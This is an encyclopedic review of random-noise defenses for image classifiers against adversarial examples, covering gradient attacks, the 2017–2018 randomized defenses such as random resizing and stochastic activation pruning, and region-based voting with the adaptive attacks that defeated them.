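# Random noise defenses against adversarial examples, from the heuristics of 2017 to certified Gaussian smoothing

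## Adversarial examples and why random noise looked like a remedy

Random noise defenses are meant to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly to make the classifier get them wrong. These defenses draw random values for each prediction, for instance by adding noise to the image. Several groups published such defenses in 2017 and 2018, and attackers soon broke the best-known ones. One version adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and takes a vote over the classifier's predictions. In 2018 and 2019, other researchers proved that the result of this vote stays the same under every perturbation below a size they could compute. All of this work grew out of the observation that neural networks tolerate a lot of random noise but can be fooled by very small deliberate changes.

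### Classifiers, perturbations and attackers

An image classifier is a function that takes an image, represented as a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The value of d is 784 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits; 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes; and roughly 150,000 at the usual resolution for ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes.

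Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss L(x, y), which is large when the network gives the true class y of image x a low probability. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gradient is a list of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one pixel value rises. The backward pass used in training also computes this gradient, so obtaining it takes little computation.

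Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods*, give the example of a photograph of a bagel that a network labels a piano after a change no person would notice. They add that logistic regression and tree-based models have the same weakness. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to an original x under some distance measure and that the classifier gets wrong. The two most common measures are ℓ2, the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value. A third, ℓ1, is the sum of all the changes. An ℓ∞ limit of about 0.031, common for CIFAR-10, lets the attacker change every value by up to about 3% of its range, for an ℓ2 length of at most 1.7.

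What the attacker knows matters as much as how much the attacker may change the input. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the details of the defense. When the defense is random, Athalye and colleagues let the attacker know the distribution of the random values but not the values drawn at test time, and this became the usual convention. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access alone does not make a test good, because a standard attack that ignores the defense may fail for reasons that a small change to the attack would remove. An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense after that defense has been fully specified.

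### Three gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step. It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by a fixed amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step. After each step, it projects the result back into the allowed set and recomputes the gradient, which lets the attack follow a curved loss surface. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the projection keeps every value within ε of its original.

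Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. It minimizes ‖x′ − x‖² + c · g(x′), where g is the margin by which the true class outscores the next-highest class, or zero once the classifier is wrong. The attack searches over the constant c to balance the two terms. Once g reaches zero, moving further from x only increases the first term, so in its basic form the attack ends just across the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. PGD with a large ε does not penalize distance within its limit, so it can continue past the boundary. Li and colleagues rate PGD and C&W as the most effective gradient attacks, and defenders have commonly tested against one or both.

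### Why noise is so much weaker than an attack

The difference between random and deliberate perturbations is easiest to see in a binary linear classifier, which decides by the sign of w·x + b. The shortest path to the decision boundary is parallel to w. Moving a distance t along this path changes w·x + b by t‖w‖, so the attacker needs a perturbation of length only |w·x + b|/‖w‖.

Independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to every value, has an average squared length of dσ², so its length is close to σ√d. But its component along w is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ, regardless of d, so nearly all the length is in directions that do not affect the decision. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5 but typically moves the image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary.

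Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the error rate under noise to infer the distance to the nearest error. If a linear classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy copies of an image, its decision boundary lies at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 therefore puts the nearest error at distance 0.23, less than a twentieth of the distance to a typical noisy copy.

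The same gap appears when perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the entries of w all have about the same magnitude. Changing every pixel value by ε with the right sign moves the image ε√d along w, while changing each by ε with a random sign moves it only about ε. FGSM finds all the right signs in one step, at least where the classifier is close to linear.

Networks are not linear, so this analysis may apply to them only in part. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, had distinguished robustness to random noise from adversarial robustness in theory for simple classifiers. A year later, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general result in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the decision boundary is flat enough, the distance one must move in a random direction to change the label is √d times the distance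 to the nearest adversarial example, up to constant factors. They measured flatness by the largest balls that fit on either side of the boundary and touch it, with larger balls meaning a flatter boundary.

Their theorem also covers an attacker who can optimize only within a random subspace of m dimensions. This attacker needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the smallest possible. If m is 1% of d, that is only ten times the minimum, which can still be too faint to see. Noise is harmless because it is random in almost every direction, and optimizing within a small subspace can be enough to make it harmful.

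Fawzi and colleagues checked the √(d/m) rule on four combinations of network and dataset, from a small network on MNIST to VGG-19 on ImageNet. The average ratio of measured to predicted distance stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 for subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full dimension. Even the smallest subspaces tested were far larger than a single random direction, where the theorem's constants are also looser, but the effect is almost certainly large because √d is around 400 for ImageNet. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, later proved the √d factor for Gaussian noise, again for linear classifiers and those with locally flat boundaries. Ford and colleagues found that trained CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks also mostly follow the linear formula. They compared the noise level that produces 1% errors with the distance to the nearest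 error PGD could find, and most test images fell close to the predicted line.

Noise looked like a remedy because a classifier can still label a clean image correctly under random noise many times larger in norm than the perturbation that would fool it. A defender might therefore add enough noise to mask the perturbation and still get the right label. But *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows that if a classifier is exactly linear, its most frequent answer under Gaussian noise is the same as its prediction without noise, because the noise pushes an adversarial example back over the boundary slightly less than half the time. Any benefit must come from the curvature of real decision boundaries.

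### How fragile adversarial examples are

Real decision boundaries seem to curve in the defender's favour, at least around the examples the usual attacks find. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, attacked undefended networks with PGD and C&W, tuned to keep the perturbation as small as possible, until accuracy fell to 0%. They then disturbed the adversarial images with noise before classifying them. The best amount of noise restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, against 93.56% and 76.13% on clean images. Recovery that far above one half means the region of wrong answers around these examples is narrower than a half-space.

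Dziedzic and Krishnan examined the shape of the confidence function to explain why noise restores the correct labels of adversarial examples. Both its slope and its strongest curvature tended to be larger near adversarial examples than near natural images, so a small disturbance changes the prediction more easily there. Reducing the number of colours or compressing the image restored about as many labels as adding uniform or Gaussian noise, so the size of the disturbance mattered and its randomness made little difference.

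Earlier experiments were less encouraging. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers on MNIST and ImageNet, and classified 100 noisy copies of each image at every noise level. The adversarial images were less stable than the originals, but they were not isolated points, and noise had to be considerably stronger than the adversarial perturbation to move them out of the wrong class completely. This fits the √d argument, since noise of the same length as the perturbation barely moves the image in the directions that affect its classification. A worse case is possible in theory. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that adversarial examples can occupy a vanishingly small volume, so that some small change would undo them, while random noise is still very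 unlikely to restore the right label.

Adversarial examples are fragile partly because an attack that minimizes distortion leaves its result close to the decision boundary, where noise can push it back across. Dziedzic and Krishnan describe a "recovery window" in which the noise is large enough to overwhelm the perturbation but small enough to leave the image recognizable. An attacker can close this window by accepting a somewhat larger perturbation, without knowing which defense is in use. They also used a single adaptive step to build adversarial images against a defense that adds Laplace noise, then tested the images on a CIFAR-10 network defended with Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell to 23.8%, and to zero when the number of steps was unlimited. The high recovery rates were therefore measured against attackers who did not expect noise. Measurements in that setting also encouraged region-based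 classification, a 2017 defense that votes over random points near the input.

### Early uses of noise

Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried the idea soon after the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks, in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They added Gaussian noise to MNIST images, and in some runs to the hidden layers too, and averaged the predictions over 20 passes. On a convolutional network, noise of σ = 0.1 at every layer recovered more than 35% of the adversarial examples with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Plain Gaussian blurring recovered more than half. Gu and Rigazio had assumed that a network's blind spots are small and local, but concluded that they must be fairly large.

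They also recognized that an attacker can carry the gradient back through any preprocessing step and search for new adversarial examples against the whole system, an approach that would later defeat many defenses. When they put a trained denoising network in front of the classifier and attacked the two together, the attack succeeded with smaller perturbations than it needed against the classifier alone.

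Noise can also be added during training. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, trained on ten noisy copies of each image, with σ = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, and in one variant capped the output of each unit. They reasoned that training on adversarial examples makes a network robust in only a few directions, whereas Gaussian noise covers many and makes the network's confidence fall gradually as inputs move away from a known image. The network draws no noise at test time, so it is not a randomized defense in the sense used here. Training with noise alone raised the average perturbation needed, relative to the size of the image, from 0.202 to 0.440 against an attack that took small FGSM steps until the label changed.

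Training on noise still helped against a stronger attack, but far less than the FGSM figures suggested. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defense from its description and ran the unmodified C&W attack on it. The attack succeeded every time. The full defense raised the mean ℓ2 perturbation from 2.04 to 2.58 on MNIST and from 0.56 to 0.67 on CIFAR-10, an increase of roughly 20 to 30%. Ford and colleagues likewise found that training on noise helps moderately, but less than adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh as it learns.

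### Two hopes placed in randomness

Researchers who moved the randomness to test time had two different reasons for doing so, and many defenses mixed them.

Random noise seemed promising partly because it changes the network unpredictably with each prediction. An attacker cannot know which version will classify the image, and a perturbation tuned to one version may fail on the next. The attacker's gradients also change with each draw. Athalye and colleagues call these stochastic gradients and note that an attack relying on one sample estimates the true gradient poorly. But a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the noise and can look for a perturbation that works on most draws. Expectation over transformation does this by averaging gradients.

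The other hope was that averaging would help, because a network's answer at one exact point may be a fluke of a narrow region, while its typical answer over a neighbourhood should be steadier. This argument does not depend on secrecy. Cohen and colleagues express the idea as a new classifier g, whose answer at x is the class that the original network f returns most often when it is given x plus Gaussian noise. A small perturbation shifts the centre of the noise distribution slightly, so most of the shifted distribution overlaps the old one.

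The two hopes correspond to two ways of producing an answer. A single-draw prediction draws the random values once and returns the result. A majority vote draws many times and returns the most frequent class, or the class with the highest average probability. Suppose an adversarial image gets the wrong class on 10% of draws. A vote over 100 draws will almost never be wrong, but an attacker who can resubmit the image 20 times to a single-draw system has an 88% chance of at least one success. If the wrong class comes up on 60% of draws in a two-class problem, a single draw is still right 40% of the time, while a vote over 100 draws is wrong about 97% of the time. Voting removes most of the effect of chance, whether it would help the attacker or the defender, so its security depends on how much an attacker can shift the underlying frequencies.

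## Random resizing, random pruning and random image transformations, 2017 to early 2018

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted three randomized defenses for its 2018 meeting. One resizes and pads the image at random, one switches off random units inside the network, and one replaces the image with random crops or a partly random reconstruction. All three teams relied on the attacker not knowing the random values, and they reported good accuracy under attacks that broke undefended networks. Adaptive attacks later broke all three defenses, so the reported accuracies mostly reflect which attacks each team tried.

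### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, put two random steps in front of an unchanged ImageNet network. The first resizes the 299 × 299 pixel image to r × r, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330. The second places the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fills the rest with zeros.

An image of size r fits in the frame at 332 − r horizontal positions and as many vertical ones, which makes (332 − r)² placements. That is 33² = 1,089 placements for the smallest size and 2² = 4 for the largest. Adding up all 32 sizes gives the number of possible patterns for one image:

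2² + 3² + … + 33² = (33 × 34 × 67)/6 − 1 = 12,528

Xie and colleagues reasoned that a multi-step attack overfits its perturbation to one network, so slightly changing the image's scale or position should defeat it. One-step attacks such as FGSM are weaker but transfer better between models. The team proposed combining the random layers with adversarial training to defend against these one-step attacks.

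Xie and colleagues tested the defense on 5,000 ImageNet images that four networks all classified correctly, so accuracy without an attack or a defense was 100%. Inception-v3, ResNet-v2-101 and Inception-ResNet-v2 had ordinary training. The fourth network was an Inception-ResNet-v2 with ensemble adversarial training, in which the training set includes adversarial examples computed on other networks. They retrained none of the networks. They ran each defended network three times and averaged the accuracies, so the results describe predictions made from a single random draw. With the random layers, accuracy on clean images ranged from 97.3% for Inception-v3 to 99.3% for Inception-ResNet-v2.

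The attacks were FGSM, C&W and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. Xie and colleagues gave the attacker three levels of knowledge:

- In the vanilla attack, the attacker does not know about the random layers and attacks the original network.
- In the single-pattern attack, the attacker knows about the layers but optimizes against one fixed pattern, the image at its original size in the centre of the frame.
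- In the ensemble-pattern attack, the attacker looks for one perturbation that works on 21 fixed patterns at once. These combine the sizes 299, 307, 315 and 323 with five positions each, plus a single pattern at size 331, which the defense itself never draws.

The ensemble-pattern attack took so much computation that they ran it on only 500 images. The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3.

| Attack | No defense | Vanilla | Single-pattern | Ensemble-pattern |
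|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

When the attacker ignored the defense, accuracy under C&W was 96.9%, close to the 97.3% on clean images, as one would expect from an attack that stops just across the decision boundary. Knowing one pattern did not help the attacker. With 21 patterns, accuracy fell to 62.9%. The same perturbations left an accuracy of only 0.6% on those 21 patterns, so they had fitted them and transferred only partly to the rest. Since going from one pattern to 21 lowered accuracy by about 34 percentage points, a larger or more varied set would probably have lowered it further.

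The defense did much worse against FGSM. Under the ensemble-pattern version of the attack, Inception-v3 was no more accurate with the defense than without it, and ResNet-v2-101 was only 21.7% accurate. One-step attacks don't usually do more damage than C&W, but the comparison is uneven because FGSM uses the full perturbation of 10/255 it is allowed, while C&W minimizes distortion. The adversarially trained network with the random layers did far better, with 87.9% accuracy under this FGSM attack and 86.1% under C&W, again with 21 patterns.

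Xie and colleagues also reduced the randomness to see how small a change would disrupt an attack. They enlarged the images to 330 pixels, which leaves only four positions in the frame, then had the attacker optimize against three positions and tested on the fourth. Inception-v3 kept 70.2% accuracy under C&W. When they instead resized the adversarial image by a single pixel, it kept 97.8%. The perturbations were narrowly fitted to the patterns used to make them. However, these results are weak evidence of security, since a white-box attacker would know all four positions and could easily include the last one.

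Colour changes worked less well. Random brightness restored Inception-v3's accuracy to only 34.5% under the vanilla C&W attack, compared with 96.9% for resizing and padding. Training had already included random brightness changes, and these changes do not move any part of the perturbation.

Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attacker would consider all 12,528 patterns, but called this "computationally impossible" because fooling so many at once would take extremely long and might not converge. This assumes that the attacker must process every pattern. An attacker could also draw 21 new patterns at each step, which takes no more computation than reusing the same 21, but Xie and colleagues did not test this.

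### Second place in the NIPS 2017 contest

The defense also did well against attacks by other teams. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, another large machine learning conference. Teams submitted attacks and defenses as programs. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 new images similar to those in ImageNet, with ℓ∞ limits from 4/255 to 16/255, and ran every defense on the results. A defense's score was the share of these images it classified correctly. The attacks were black-box and could not query the defenses.

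Xie and colleagues put the random layers in front of the adversarially trained network and entered it in the competition. They narrowed the range of sizes to 310–330 pixels, flipped the image in half of the draws and averaged the predictions over 30 patterns, which made the entry a majority vote. The entry scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second among 107 defenses. The same network without the random layers scored 0.773 and ranked 56th.

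The gap between those two scores probably exaggerates the benefit of randomization. Tramèr and colleagues, who had trained the network, report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that they released it publicly after the contest's first round, so rival teams could compute its gradients. But those teams did not know about the random layers, so Xie's entry faced something close to the vanilla attack, the easiest to defend against of the three settings in his team's experiments.

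Randomness was also not necessary for a high score, since the first- and fourth-placed entries were both deterministic. The winner scored 0.953 by using a trained network to remove perturbations before classification. The fourth-placed entry scored 0.912 by passing the image through a small median filter, which replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, and averaging several adversarially trained networks.

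The scores are also averages over many weak attacks, including 65 that aimed for a specific wrong class and rarely succeeded. Against the single attack that was most effective against it, Xie's entry classified only 25.2% of images correctly. The winner's worst-case score was 11.8%, and no defense in the contest had a worst-case score above 53.6%.

Sangxia Huang's entry, which placed second in the contest among attacks that aimed for any wrong class, already used randomness. It averaged gradients over several networks and over random geometric distortions of the image, so that the perturbation would work on unknown classifiers. It fooled every defense on at least 34% of images, the highest worst-case rate of any attack.

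### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, put the randomness inside the network instead of in the image. They started from game theory and described attack and defense as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss:

min over π, max over ρ of E[ J(M(θ), x + δ, y) ]

Here J is the loss, θ the network's weights, M a random modification of the network drawn from the defender's strategy π, and δ a perturbation drawn from the attacker's strategy ρ, with no value larger than λ. The best strategies in such games are usually mixed, which means each player chooses moves at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock is easy to beat. This gives the defender a reason to consider randomness but does not determine which random modification to use.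 Dhillon and colleagues proposed stochastic activation pruning (SAP) as a plausible mixed strategy and tested it, but did not derive it as the solution of the game.

SAP works on activations, the output values h₁, h₂, … of the units in a layer. At each layer, it does the following:

1. It gives each unit a probability proportional to the size of its activation: pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ|hₖ|.
2. It draws a unit r times with these probabilities, so the same unit can come up more than once.
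3. It sets the activation of every unit that never came up to zero.
4. It divides each remaining activation by that unit's chance of coming up at least once, qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ.

Unit j takes the value hⱼ/qⱼ with probability qⱼ and is zero otherwise, so its expected value is still hⱼ. If the network were linear, its average output under SAP would equal its original output. Real networks are not linear, but Dhillon and colleagues found the two outputs close enough to use SAP on a trained network without further training.

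The number of draws r controls how much SAP changes the network. If r is very large, almost every unit survives and SAP does nothing, while a small r reduces accuracy on clean images. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (Dhillon and Carlini, 2020) corrects the first attack on SAP, and the corrected attack still breaks the defense. The paper gives the recommended r as the number of units in the layer. In a wide layer, a unit with an average activation then survives about 63% of the time, one with three times the average 95% of the time, and one with a tenth of the average less than 10% of the time. Rescaling compensates for this by raising the weak unit's activation to slightly more than the layer's average when it survives.

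Dropout, a common training method, also switches off random units, but with the same probability for each. Dhillon and colleagues found that dropout at test time gave little protection. Adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations, or multiplying them by it, didn't help much either. They could not explain why SAP helped when these methods did not.

Dhillon and colleagues ran their main experiments on a ResNet-20 network that classified 89.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. The attacker took a single FGSM step, following a gradient averaged over 100 draws of SAP's randomness. They report that SAP raised accuracy from 66.3% to 78.5% when the attack could change each pixel by at most λ = 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. SAP raised accuracy from 56.4% to 72.7% at λ = 2 and by 12.8 percentage points at λ = 4, but lowered it by 6.5 points on clean images and by 5.2 at λ = 16. Using 1,000 draws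 made the attack stronger, but the network with SAP was still more accurate than the undefended one at the two smallest limits. They estimated that attacking 512 images on eight graphics processors took about 0.6 hours with 100 draws and 6 hours with 1,000.

SAP also helped when combined with adversarial training, adding nearly 8 points at λ = 16 and λ = 32. Dhillon and colleagues also applied it to a network that plays Atari games. Without an attack, SAP lowered scores in all six games, by between 4.5% and 65.8%. Under attack, it improved the score in every reported case but one.

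Athalye and colleagues describe SAP as tested only with a single step, but the published SAP paper also contains a short iterative attack. The attack took steps of size 1, so four steps at λ = 4, and averaged ten draws at each step. At λ = 4, the undefended network's accuracy fell to 31.0%, while SAP kept 76.7%. But when Dhillon and colleagues computed the perturbations on the undefended network and applied them to SAP, its accuracy fell to 50.8%. They attributed the greater success of the attack that ignored the defense to iterative attacks on SAP being noisy and computationally demanding.

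The number of draws seems to have mattered more than the number of steps. At λ = 2, SAP's accuracy was 72.7% against one step with 100 draws and 80.2% against two steps with ten draws each. Ten draws apparently gave too noisy a gradient. The high accuracy under the iterative attack is therefore weak evidence that SAP had removed adversarial examples, especially since λ = 4 is only half the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

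The tests of SAP also don't match the theory behind it. Dhillon and colleagues averaged SAP's output over multiple forward passes before taking the prediction. Averaging removes most of the randomness, so the argument for mixed strategies is no longer a reason to expect protection.

### Random crops, dropped pixels and image quilting

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried to remove the perturbation before classification. They tested five transformations on ImageNet. JPEG compression and reduction to 3 bits of colour depth are deterministic, while the other three can be random.

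**Cropping and rescaling** takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the classifier's predictions. Each crop covers about 16% of the image. The crop positions are random, but cropping and rescaling are differentiable, so an attacker can compute a gradient through any given crop.

**Total variance minimization** keeps each pixel value with probability one half and builds a new image z from those it keeps, by minimizing

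‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z)

M is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the total variation TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. The first term keeps z close to the input at the kept values. The second removes fine detail, which should include most of the perturbation. The choice of values is random, and the result is hard to differentiate because it is the solution of an optimization problem.

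**Image quilting** rebuilds the image from a database of a million 5 × 5 patches taken from clean training images. For each place in the image, it finds the K database patches most similar to the input there, picks one at random and joins the patches along seams that hide the edges. None of the attacker's pixels reach the classifier, although the attacker can still influence which patches are selected. This selection is discrete, so it has no useful gradient, and it is random only if K is greater than 1.

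Guo and colleagues argued that a strong transformation should be both random and non-differentiable. An attacker could not compute gradients through a non-differentiable transformation. If the transformation were also random, the attacker would need a perturbation that works on the whole distribution of transformed images, which is harder than fooling the network on one image.

They did not test against an attacker who tried to do this. In their "gray-box" setting, the attacker knew the network and its weights but not the transformation, and so attacked the network alone. They measured each perturbation by its ℓ2 length relative to the image's. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76% of clean images correctly. Under attack, it classified 40–60% correctly with random crops and 30–40% with total variance minimization or quilting.

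Accuracy on clean images also fell, particularly with quilting, because the network had not been trained on quilted images. Guo and colleagues therefore trained new networks on transformed images and attacked those. The table gives accuracy at a relative perturbation size of 0.06, with an ensemble adversarially trained network for comparison. Iterative FGSM used ten steps.

| Attack | Crops | Total variance minimization | Quilting | Ensemble adversarial training |
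|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 80.3% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% | 69.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% | 1.8% |
| C&W | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% | 22.2% |

The transformations did much better than adversarial training against every attack except FGSM, but the attacker knew the whole adversarially trained model and only part of the transformation defenses. Guo and colleagues noted this advantage. They also noted that adversarial training had an advantage of its own, because it had used FGSM examples while their defenses assumed nothing about the attack.

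Accuracy was even higher in the black-box setting, where the attacker targeted an ordinary ResNet-50 and the defender used a different network trained on transformed images. An Inception-v4 network that combined all three transformations had an accuracy of 70.4% to 71.5% under the four attacks, compared with 75.1% on clean images.

Guo and colleagues concluded from the gray-box results that randomness was particularly important, because the random transformations had held up better than JPEG compression and reduced colour depth. But the comparison does not isolate randomness, since cropping away most of an image or rebuilding it from patches also changes it far more than mild compression does. In some of their experiments, quilting was not random because they set K = 1. They did this when they applied it to the ordinary network and in a black-box test where it stopped 80–90% of strong attacks,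 so those results must come from the reconstruction.

### Attacks on one draw or a few fixed draws

All three evaluations assumed an attacker who makes little use of the defense's randomness. Xie and colleagues let the attacker optimize against at most 21 patterns chosen in advance. Guo and colleagues did not let the attacker include the transformation in the attack, and left attacks designed for their defenses to future work. Dhillon and colleagues came closest to a full attack because they averaged over fresh draws, but they took only one step or a few steps with noisy gradients. None of them ran an attack for many steps, with new draws at each step, until it stopped improving.

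Xie and Dhillon both pointed out that stronger attacks take more computation. Athalye and colleagues reject this as a measure of security, arguing that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more secure than an equally robust one that takes one second.

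## Region-based classification and the attack that defeated it

The three ICLR defenses relied mainly on the attacker not knowing the random values. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) proposed a defense that relies on averaging instead. It takes a majority vote over random points around the input, so its answer hardly changes from one run to the next. Cao and Gong presented the paper at a computer security conference and later extended it with more attacks, which changed some of the numbers. The figures below come from the extended version unless stated otherwise.

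### A vote over a hypercube

Cao and Gong first tested a single MNIST image, a randomly chosen 0. They ran three versions of the targeted C&W attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, against each of the other nine digits as a target. The versions minimize the perturbation's ℓ2 length, its ℓ∞ size or its ℓ0 size, which is the number of pixel values it changes. They then drew 10,000 random points around each adversarial image, changing every pixel value by up to 0.3. For most of the adversarial images, the network labelled a majority of these points 0, the correct class. It also correctly labelled almost all the points around the original image.

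The defense repeats this procedure for every input x. It uses the hypercube

B(x, r) = { y in [0, 1]ᵈ : |yⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ r for every j }

which contains every image whose pixel values all lie within r of those in x. The defense draws m = 1,000 points uniformly from the hypercube, runs the network on each and returns the most frequent class. This estimates which class takes up the most volume in the hypercube. The network needs no retraining, but each prediction takes 1,000 times as much computation.

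To choose r, Cao and Gong used 5,000 clean images set aside from the training data. They raised r from zero in steps of 0.01 until the vote became less accurate on these images than the network alone, then went back one step. They wanted the largest r that did not reduce accuracy, because a larger r forces an attacker to move the image further past the decision boundary. This gave r = 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. The search uses no adversarial examples, so it doesn't fit r to a particular attack, but it also doesn't measure robustness.

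A uniform random change between −r and r to each pixel value has a standard deviation of r/√3. A typical point in the hypercube therefore lies about 4.85 from the centre on MNIST and 0.64 on CIFAR-10, in ℓ2 distance. This is two to three times the length of the average C&W perturbation. But if the classifier were linear, the noise would typically move the image towards or away from the boundary by only 0.17 on MNIST and 0.012 on CIFAR-10. The vote can therefore undo a perturbation only if the perturbed image is very close to the boundary or if the boundary curves strongly around it.

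Cao and Gong did not prove that their method was robust to perturbations of any given size, and a guarantee for uniform noise this narrow could cover only tiny perturbations. Cohen and colleagues later called the method a heuristic forerunner of their certified vote. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes it as smoothing with uniform noise, proposed without a guarantee.

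### Results against existing attacks

The vote did not lower accuracy on clean test images, which stayed at 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10. Cao and Gong tested robustness on 100 correctly classified images from each dataset, running every targeted attack once for each of the nine wrong classes. They computed the perturbations on the base classifier, the ordinary network without the vote. The success rate of C&W ℓ2 fell from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. The conference paper had used one random target per image and reported 0% and 2%.

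These rates are so low partly because a vote over 1,000 points needs only a slight majority of correct labels, so a boundary that curves slightly in the defender's favour is enough to correct most examples that end close to it.

The vote was much less effective against untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong class. Cao and Gong built these from the targeted attacks by keeping the smallest successful perturbation among the nine targets. The table gives the attacks' success rates against the vote.

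| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W ℓ2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| C&W ℓ∞ | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| C&W ℓ0 | 19.1% | 95% | 6.3% | 41% |
| FGSM | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Iterative FGSM | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |

FGSM, the simplest attack in the table, succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. Its average ℓ∞ perturbation was 0.0079, up from 0.0065 without the defense but still about a quarter of the usual limit of 0.031. Cao and Gong noticed that attacks needing larger perturbations against the undefended network tended to do better against the vote, and suggested that these attacks end further from the decision boundary. FGSM had exposed the same weakness in random resizing and padding.

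Adversarial training and defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own confidence scores, both lowered accuracy on clean images slightly, and the C&W attack still succeeded 100% of the time against each. However, Cao and Gong used an early form of adversarial training with examples from DeepFool and left out the stronger form based on PGD because it lowers accuracy on clean images too much. Their comparison therefore does not show how the vote ranks against the best alternative of the time.

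### Stretched and high-confidence perturbations

Cao and Gong assumed a white-box attacker who knows the network, r and m. Gradient attacks need an output that changes smoothly with the input, but a vote returns only a class, so they called their classifier non-differentiable and did not attack it directly. Instead, their attacker computes an adversarial example on the base classifier and submits it to the vote.

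They did adapt the attack in one way. If x′ is the adversarial example that C&W finds for an image x, the adapted attack moves further in the same direction:

x″ = x + (1 + α)(x′ − x)

It then clips the pixel values to between 0 and 1. On MNIST, the best version started from C&W ℓ2 and succeeded 50% of the time at α = 0.25 and 64% at α = 1, which doubles the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the best version started from C&W ℓ∞ and reached 50% at α = 0.75 and 85% at α = 1.8. Larger values of α lowered the success rate because the image moved past the target class into a third class.

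This attack is weak because it only scales up a C&W perturbation, which is optimized to cross the boundary in the shortest distance. Moving further in the same direction may not reach a point where the target class fills most of the hypercube, so an image may have an adversarial example nearby even if the attack fails at every α.

C&W already had a better option, a confidence setting k that makes the attack continue until the target class outscores every other class by at least k. Cao and Gong left it out of the conference paper because the developers of MagNet, another defense, had found high-confidence examples easy to detect. (Carlini and Wagner broke MagNet the same year.) In the extended paper, Cao and Gong tested the setting and found that the attack succeeded against the vote 100% of the time. On MNIST, this required k of about 20 and an average perturbation 70% larger than at k =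 0. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had to be 100% larger.

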